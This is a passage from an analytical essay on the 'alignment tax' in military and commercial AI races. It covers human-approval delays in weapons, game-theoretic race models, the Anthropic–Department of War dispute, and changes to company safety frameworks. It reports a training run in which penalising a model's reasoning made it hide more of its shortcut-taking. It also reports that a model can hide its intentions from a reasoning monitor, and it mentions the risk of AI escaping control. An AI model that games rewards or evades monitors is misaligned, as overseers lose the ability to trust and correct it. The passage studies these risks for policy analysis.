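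A government also can't easily tell how careful its rival is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge how thoroughly a rival has tested its systems. A government that assumes its rival is reckless has reason to skip its own safety work, because it expects the work to put it behind and the rival to endanger it anyway.

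For these reasons, states are least likely to accept an alignment tax in military competition. But it doesn't follow that a small lead in AI would win a war, or that every safety measure would make a state lose its lead.

### What a few seconds of human approval cost

Suppose a person has to approve each action an AI system proposes, and each check takes five seconds. This delay hardly matters in logistics. One check makes a supply convoy's eight-hour trip about 0.02 percent longer. Even a plan with 1,000 decisions needs less than an hour and a half of checking, which several officers could share.

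In missile defence, a five-second check can decide whether a missile gets through. Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 seconds before impact. Its defences take 6 seconds to track the missile and 10 seconds for each attempt to shoot it down, so they have time for two attempts. With the check, they have time for only one. If each attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time, the chance that the missile gets through rises from 9 to 30 percent.

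The check may still save lives. Suppose the object on the radar could be an airliner carrying as many people as the ship, a hit on either would kill everyone aboard, and the person checking can always tell an airliner from a missile. The check then reduces expected deaths unless the crew is already more than 81 percent sure that the object is a missile. The crew might well be that sure in the middle of an attack, but almost certainly wouldn't be on a quiet day near a civilian air route.

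A drone swarm creates a queue when drones arrive faster than one person can check them. If each check takes five seconds and 40 drones arrive over two minutes, one person can check only 24 of them in time. If they arrived one every six seconds, no queue would form, and the delay for each would stay at five seconds. An officer could instead approve an attack on the whole swarm with a single check. That would remove most of the delay but also much of the protection, because nobody would look at each target.

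In cyber defence, the harm from waiting for human approval depends on how fast an intrusion spreads. Suppose a person needs one minute to approve disconnecting the infected computers. In that minute, the number of infections grows by about 1 percent if it doubles every hour, but 64-fold if it doubles every ten seconds.

American policy leaves room for all these arrangements. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, where waiting for a person can be most damaging. A 2026 presidential memorandum ordered a review of the directive. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) writes that people still can't agree on what counts as an autonomous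 weapon.

Military doctrine is moving towards requiring less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The principles say that a person initiates each action in current systems, and they anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors adds no delay, but has to notice a mistake and stop it in time, which would be difficult in the missile example. The document says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

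Armed forces faced this choice long before AI. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall that President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, partly in case they couldn't reach him. Eisenhower knew this raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war.

### Months of testing

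Safety work can also delay a weapon before it reaches the troops. The Department of War's January 2026 memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for the newest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

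If developers release a better model every three months, a six-month review leaves soldiers using a model two generations old. The 30-day target would nearly close that gap, but testers would have only a sixth of the time.

A later memorandum on defences against drones shows why this approach is sensible and also why it is risky. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Delay is dangerous for a base with no working defence. The memorandum also forbids a service to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Removing a duplicate review reduces the alignment tax with little loss of safety. However, the memorandum also says legal reviews of counter-drone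 weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and a hurried first review could miss something.

Congress could protect some safeguards from the Barrier Removal Board by writing them into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill for 2027 that would do this for the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The board could presumably waive that requirement now, because it is departmental policy, but could not waive it once it was a statute.

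### When a trailing state gambles

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues examine which states would deploy a dangerous technology before learning to use it safely. Two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but carries the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both states. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can deploy it without risk. The alignment tax in this model is the time a state spends waiting.

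Victory is worth 0, disaster −1, and defeat −e, where e is enmity. This is the same enmity as in the earlier models, but every payoff is lowered by 1. Suppose, as a simplification, that a trailing state will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing without a disaster. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.2 − 0.5e, so the state deploys if its enmity is above 0.4.

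| Chance of winning by deploying now | Risk of disaster | State gambles if enmity exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.14 |

The more capable a state is, the less hostile it has to be before the gamble makes sense. A state with little chance of winning has to be extremely hostile.

In the full model, a trailing state can also catch up while it waits. A state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it draws level, so a close race is more dangerous in that case. A very hostile state that is not far behind cuts corners on safety, and catching up reduces the danger because the state can then compete with a safer version. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but think Russia might.

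A leader may therefore create the most danger by pulling ahead of a hostile rival that can still compete. In this model, enmity either increases the risk of disaster or has no effect on it.

Making the technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In one set of calculations, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, both states can hold back, deploying only a weaker, safer version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, though further safety improvements eventually reduce it.

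These results describe the safest equilibrium available to the two states, so distrustful governments could end up in a more dangerous one. The model also assumes that both sides consider disaster worse than defeat.

### What keeps a small lead from deciding a war

Nuclear weapons limit how much a state can lose by having worse AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but wouldn't risk losing a major city to do so. A state that can still retaliate after an attack therefore keeps much of what it has, even if its rival's AI is better. Suppose it keeps the equivalent of 80 percent of the winner's payoff if its rival wins without a disaster. Suppose also that the rival has skipped safety work, so the rival's victory carries the same risk of disaster as the state's own victory would without the tax. At m = 10, a 6.3 percent risk is then enough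 to justify a 5 percent tax, whereas the risk would have to be 25.1 percent for a state that would lose everything.

This protection depends on both sides believing that the weapons would survive a first strike. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a state that wrongly fears losing its nuclear weapons may be quicker to use them in a crisis.

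Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department has historically under-deployed AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives October 2027 as the target date for a pathway to the command, and the four-star commander would need Senate confirmation. The army aims to field several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028.

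If an army needs two years to put a new model to use, and chance events in the bureaucracy can shift that by six months either way, a one-month lead in the laboratory will rarely produce a lead on the battlefield. If the army needs only 30 days, a one-month lead is as long as the whole adoption period. Faster adoption would therefore make small leads more decisive in military competition, even if the technology advanced no faster.

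In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth says the lesson of the war in Ukraine is "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that an army needs a system built to adapt. If he's right, a safety method that makes each drone 5 percent less accurate could be easier to tolerate than one that delays every software update. The accuracy loss stays the same size, while the delays let a faster rival keep changing its tactics before the slower army has responded.

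Commanders also need weapons that obey them. The Department of War says its directive on autonomy exists to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". A weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition, may kill friendly troops, and can start a fight that no commander ordered. Preventing this is part of making the weapon work, so an army has reason to invest in it even in a race.

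Obedience to a commander is only one part of safety. An army has less reason to want a system that refuses unlawful orders. It also can't easily use ordinary exercises to detect a small chance that a much more capable system will escape control.

### Whether superintelligence would remove these limits

People who favour a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) believe it would overcome these limits. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

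That prediction depends on two conditions. First, military power would have to increase suddenly. If it grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, as they might if AI spread through economies the way industrial technology did. Second, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A state whose AI won every conventional battle still wouldn't have complete dominance over a rival that could destroy its cities.

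Katzke and Futerman accept both conditions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing self-defeating, first because they give a rival good reason to start a war. The rival might sabotage data centres through cyberattacks or bomb them with conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The racing state avoids this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it can keep an enormous project secret, or if its rivals expect to win the race. If they expect to win, the race is close and the state may well lose it.

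To win the race, a state has to avoid war, keep control of the system, and then keep its own political institutions. Suppose these three barriers are equally difficult, failure at any of them is as bad as victory is good, and nothing changes if both states hold back. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worthwhile only if the chance of passing each barrier is above 79 percent. If failure is nine times as bad as victory is good, the chance must be above 96.5 percent. But if victory is nine times as good as failure is bad, 46 percent is enough, so a leader who values victory that highly can still find the race justified.

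Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other did, and races only because it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race regardless. This conclusion assumes that governments recognise how dangerous the race is. A leader who recognises the military advantage but dismisses the risk of losing control would want to race even if the other state held back.

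Rendall and colleagues name three risks: a rival may overtake the state that started the race, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Because AI is so difficult to measure, two states could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. States that were losing ground might also be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. Removing human approval would be a cut in safety, similar to the gamble that the trailing state takes in Stafford and colleagues' model.

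Rendall and colleagues also find that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. On balance, this weakens the case for an American race, because the United States has less reason to fear coming second if China hasn't decided to race, and an American race could give China a reason to start.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute over Anthropic's Claude tested what happens when a developer refuses a military customer. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the defence department told the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions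 but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The company's chief executive objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might prove critical in future. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, even where current law allows it. Better alignment might eventually answer the first objection but not the second, since a perfectly obedient system could still be ordered to carry out surveillance.

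On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

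The lost agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The ban on contractors threatened much more, and Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had made the same two restrictions many times more expensive for the company, although neither Claude nor its rivals had changed.

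This resembles an alignment tax in that Anthropic gave up revenue that a less restrictive supplier could collect. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors. But the restrictions didn't make Claude slower or less capable at anything they permitted. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. They ruled Claude out entirely for the two prohibited uses, but the department could look elsewhere for those.

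Speed came up in the dispute only indirectly. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. During a missile attack, such a call would be far worse than a five-second check. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

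On August 27, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that on March 4, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in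 October, and the case was still open in November.

The majority's reasoning could matter for safety work beyond contracts. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks, a military buyer that needs obedient weapons may count each refusal as a defect, which would work against that kind of safety.

A large enough technical lead may protect a developer from some of this pressure. In April, while the designation was in force, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, so neither of the two prohibited uses was at issue. A developer whose models were no better than its rivals' might not have had another chance to work with the government.

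## What AI companies have done about safety costs as the stakes rose

The Department of War made Anthropic's restrictions more expensive, but companies choose most of their safety costs themselves. If small alignment taxes become intolerable as the stakes rise, 2025 and 2026 should show companies starting to drop safety measures they used to maintain. These years offer a rough test because the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and the following autumn.

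The test is rough for two reasons. Second place became more valuable too, so the revenue gap between the two companies grew much more slowly than their combined revenue. Companies also act on the prize they expect in the future.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections required for each. Over successive versions, the companies have weakened some promises about future costs, especially costs that rivals might not share. They have mostly kept the protections they already had, and in 2026 they took on several new costs.

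### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, tied stricter safeguards to higher levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

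Anthropic dropped that promise in a rewrite on February 24, 2026. It now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

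This is close to the argument about rising stakes, except that Anthropic says pausing alone could make the world less safe. Gan's model doesn't support that claim, because in it one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk even though its rivals keep racing. A pause would raise the risk only if Anthropic's presence among the leaders reduced the danger from other companies' systems by more than its own systems add. That could be true if rivals copy its safety methods, but Anthropic also has a large financial interest in believing it.

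*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing the rewrite, gives three reasons for it. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company would struggle to meet the highest requirements alone. For the last reason, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Meeting that standard would probably take help from national security agencies.

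If a company can't meet a standard at all, the potential gain doesn't affect whether it complies. Anthropic also writes that it introduced its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs", and it plans to maintain or improve them. The clearest retreat in any of the three frameworks was therefore from requirements that were extremely demanding technically, so it is weak evidence that companies abandon safeguards with small costs.

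Anthropic replaced the old promise with narrower ones about "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
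- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

The first promise resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team that is ahead can take more precautions. But neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, when a developer has the strongest incentive to avoid the alignment tax. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to it.

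Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so.

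The change is probably smaller than it sounds. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, so the old limit seems to have applied to the remaining risk. The new framework still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But if OpenAI invokes the clause, it has to stay more protective than its rival, which is easy when the rival has almost no protections.

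Google considers rivals' protections in its ordinary risk assessment, so it doesn't need a special exception. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

| Company | When a rival's weaker safety can count | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other AI systems already pose | The board and an independent trust must approve if this plays a major role |
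| OpenAI | When it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI must announce the change |
| Google | When another public model has similar abilities and weaker protections | Internal reviewers must find the remaining risk acceptable |

Comparisons like these make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second model that offers the same help. But if two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping human control, releasing the second raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent, nearly as large an increase as if it were the only one released.

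Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' protections as a factor when judging safeguards against misuse, but not against a model that might undermine human control. It allows the comparison in both cases when judging security against theft. OpenAI's clause also covers AI that improves itself, although the condition about overall risk should be hard to meet in that case.

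### Smaller changes in both directions

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. It activated ASL-3 the same month, so it relaxed the requirement just as it took effect. The company argued that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing one, and that few employees could carry out a theft. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single stolen copy could spread to many people with its safeguards removed.

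By contrast, Google raised its recommended security in April 2026 for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this increase and notes that Google also began to track some risks earlier.

Google is also unusually open about weighing safety against progress. For cyberattacks, it judges that even higher security isn't worth the "costs to innovation". For AI that could fully automate the work of its research teams, it recommends much stronger security even though the costs may be substantial. But it says the whole field must adopt this security.

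Anthropic's later revisions were mixed. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Fortune reported that the company would handle persuasion through terms of service and monitoring.

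### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The largest safety cost any of these companies disclosed came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

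OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at practice tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It paused its largest planned run for longer. It also moved risky work into more isolated computer systems, at what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research", but had yet to move many Astra workloads when it published a post about these measures on August 18.

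OpenAI had written a stricter rule in 2025. If a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had found only that Astra might be at that level, and it chose a partial halt while it worked out new security requirements.

A two-week delay matters more when the race is more decisive. With Gan's figure for decisiveness (a k of 0.075 per month), the delay would lower the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched laboratories from 33.3 to 32.5 percent. With a k of 2, the chance would fall to 15.5 percent. So OpenAI's leaders either doubted that two weeks would much affect the outcome or thought the danger was serious enough to justify lowering their chance of winning.

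The new monitoring could cost more in the long run. Detectors check each word or word fragment a model produces and pass suspicious activity to AI investigators that are more expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work. If that work and its monitoring together used 30 percent of the company's computing, the monitoring alone would use 5 percent of the total.

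Much of this cost falls on research, where a disadvantage can compound. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was spending over $600 a day on computing for AI agents. If the 20 percent overhead applied to all of that spending, monitoring would add about $120 a day for that researcher. Anthropic has already removed most of the cost of its customer filters, so OpenAI may be able to reduce its overhead too.

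The pause kept Astra off the market only briefly. In *Gemini 4 Argon* in October, the AI commentator thezvi preferred Astra and several other models to Google's latest.

### Models that companies held back

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) described it as "rolling out soon" in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* presents the model as Google's long-awaited answer to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the company had a strong commercial reason to release it at once. But The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Google opened it to everyone on October 13.

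Anthropic went further with Mythos, offering it only to selected organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Customers it turned away could still buy from a rival, so restricting access risked losing sales.

But holding back a model also keeps rivals from copying it, and the developer can still use it for its own research. Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse before Google gives outsiders access to a dangerous model, but not before Google uses the model internally or develops it further. OpenAI's August pause slowed training and research inside the company, so it is better evidence that a company will accept an alignment tax.

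### Readable reasoning, outside evaluators and Microsoft's code

Google makes a different sort of sacrifice by not penalising what Argon writes in its reasoning before it answers. As an example of why, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

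Google chose the safer method, leaving the reasoning alone, when doing so required little sacrifice. It gives up an easy way to make its models look better behaved, but probably not much capability. According to thezvi, Argon can often hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning, but then does worse on hard tasks.

Hosting outside evaluators is another burden that doesn't directly weaken a model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). These organisations work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can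 redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

For the companies, the main burdens of these evaluations are staff time, the risk of leaks and the chance of an embarrassing report. A bad report would hurt a company more as it gained customers and investors, so this last burden probably grows with the stakes even if the evaluators do the same work.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If customers chose agents mainly for their success rate, those failures could cost Microsoft sales. The company hadn't yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

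### Testing time and safety budgets

None of the three frameworks sets a minimum time for testing a model or a minimum share of staff or computing for safety. A company could cut all of these without breaking its own rules.

The frameworks give some information about how often companies test. Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests in the policy's first year finished three days after its three-month deadline. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, with earlier tests if a model's effective compute grew fourfold, because the shorter schedule had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change came before most of the growth in revenue, so it is weak evidence about the effect of higher stakes.

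OpenAI's 2025 framework relies more on automated tests, partly because the company now releases models more often. If automated tests work well, a company can spend fewer days on testing without becoming less careful. Google's Argon safety report runs to 217 pages, by thezvi's count, and covers independent testing for several kinds of risk, but its length doesn't show how much time the testers had.

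Comparing the two years properly would require each company's own figures for safety staff and computing, counted the same way in both. OpenAI's 20 percent covers only one kind of monitoring, and OpenAI gives no figure for the year before, so the 20 percent can't support this comparison. Without such figures, we can't rule out that companies published more about safety while spending a smaller share of their resources on it.

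### Why companies kept some costs and dropped others

Cheaper methods help explain why Anthropic kept its filters against weapons advice, but they can't explain why OpenAI adopted monitoring with a 20 percent overhead. To separate the effect of falling costs from that of rising stakes, researchers could follow a protection that hasn't become cheaper, such as security against theft by a hostile state. If companies weakened it after the potential gains from AI jumped, with no new finding about the danger, that would support the argument that higher stakes make safety costs harder to tolerate.

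New evidence about risk is the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's pause. The most expensive measures followed the breach and the finding about Astra within weeks. This also counts against Tan's prediction that warning shots won't slow a race. But OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation and networks instead of revising its view of the danger. The breach gave every developer similar information, so it would help to know whether rivals with no incident of their own also tightened their research systems. If they didn't, embarrassment or fear of liability probably mattered more.

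Government pressure is hard to rule out for Argon, because Google was taking part in a voluntary US process that gives officials access to models before release. Such pressure is a poor explanation for Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic published the new policy on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but it rejected the ultimatum, and such a thorough revision must have taken much longer than a day. Anthropic itself complained that the government had done too little about safety.

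Companies that care mostly about their image would probably favour safety measures that outsiders can see. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it gave METR access, so it had reason to look trustworthy. But evaluators with real access could also show whether the company was saving money on safety work that outsiders had been unable to check. If they found that testing had become shorter and less thorough while public reports grew longer, concern for its image would better explain the company's behaviour.

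The higher-stakes explanation fits Anthropic's decision to drop its promise in February best, because the company cited the danger of falling behind careless rivals. But the hardest requirements were also getting closer, and the burden of meeting them could have been reason enough. Anthropic's conduct if rivals become safer would be better evidence. It has promised to match them, even if that means delaying its own models, and a company that had used competition as an excuse would try to avoid doing so.

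Comparing companies could also help test the argument. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it has less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI from coming second in AI. If the argument is right, Google should loosen its rules less than they do. Google's stricter security levels and Anthropic's withdrawn promise fit that prediction, but OpenAI's pause doesn't.

OpenAI may find the pause harder to repeat. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, warns in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down alone. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of leading models during training, which would make its competitors pay for some of the same work.

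## Rules that make every rival pay the same cost

If California granted OpenAI's request, part of OpenAI's monitoring would become a requirement for all its rivals too. A common requirement changes the calculation because developers compete on relative capability, and two equal developers that each give up 5 percent of their capability are still equal.

Suppose two such developers compete for a $10 billion prize and the loser gets nothing. If the tax makes a product worth 5 percent less to customers, a developer that accepts the tax and wins receives $9.5 billion.

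| Decisiveness (m) | Cost of paying the tax alone | Cost to each when both pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.37 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 10 | $1.44 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 50 | $4.32 billion | $0.25 billion |

When both developers pay the tax, each still has an even chance of winning and expects $4.75 billion instead of $5 billion. A more decisive contest makes the tax far more expensive for a developer that pays alone, but doesn't change what each loses when both pay.

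The rule also makes smaller risks worth removing. If the safety work reduces the prize by 5 percent but removes a risk of disaster that would destroy it, both developers gain from the rule whenever that risk is above 5 percent. A developer acting alone would need the risk to be at least 28.8 percent at m = 10 and 86.4 percent at m = 50. Two companies could therefore each refuse the tax when acting alone but support a law that imposes it on both.

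### Outsiders and delay

A developer outside the rule gains from its rivals' caution. If a third, equal developer is exempt, then at m = 10 the tax lowers each covered developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to 27.2 percent and raises the outsider's to 45.5 percent. If the outsider starts 20 percent behind, though, its chance rises only from 5.1 to 8.2 percent.

So laboratories with a lead over outsiders can follow a common rule without falling behind, until the rule uses up the lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A rule that added three months to the development of each generation would exhaust a nine-month lead after three generations if Chinese developers kept their pace. They would probably slow down somewhat, since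 they learn partly from American models.

Even when a rule delays every laboratory equally, patients still wait longer for new drugs. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule stretches 18 months of development to 69, and the calculation leaves out both customers' losses from waiting and the public's gains in safety.

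### When two firms would stop together

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if both men mean what they say.

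In the model, two firms advance a dangerous technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

1. If its rival has stopped, another month of progress raises its profits by some percentage and exposes them to some risk of total loss. It continues if the percentage gain is larger than the risk.
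2. If its rival is still advancing, stopping doesn't end the danger. The firm would fall behind and could still lose everything, so it stops only if it expects the rival to follow.
3. If each firm can see what the other does, then once the risk exceeds the gain, either can stop and know that the other will see this and prefer to stop too. Neither goes past that point.

Suppose a month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 1 percent without competition, and also improves its odds against its rival by 4 percent. When the two firms are level, those better odds raise its market share by about 2 percent, so the total gain is 3 percent a month. If the risk of disaster starts at 0.5 percent a month and doubles every year, it reaches 3 percent after 31 months, and both firms will have stopped by then.

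Making the market ten times larger at every stage doesn't move that date. Doubling the effect of progress on the odds postpones it to 40 months, while doubling the danger brings it forward to 19 months. In this model, cooperation therefore gets harder when being ahead is worth more and easier when the technology is more dangerous, so higher stakes don't always make it harder.

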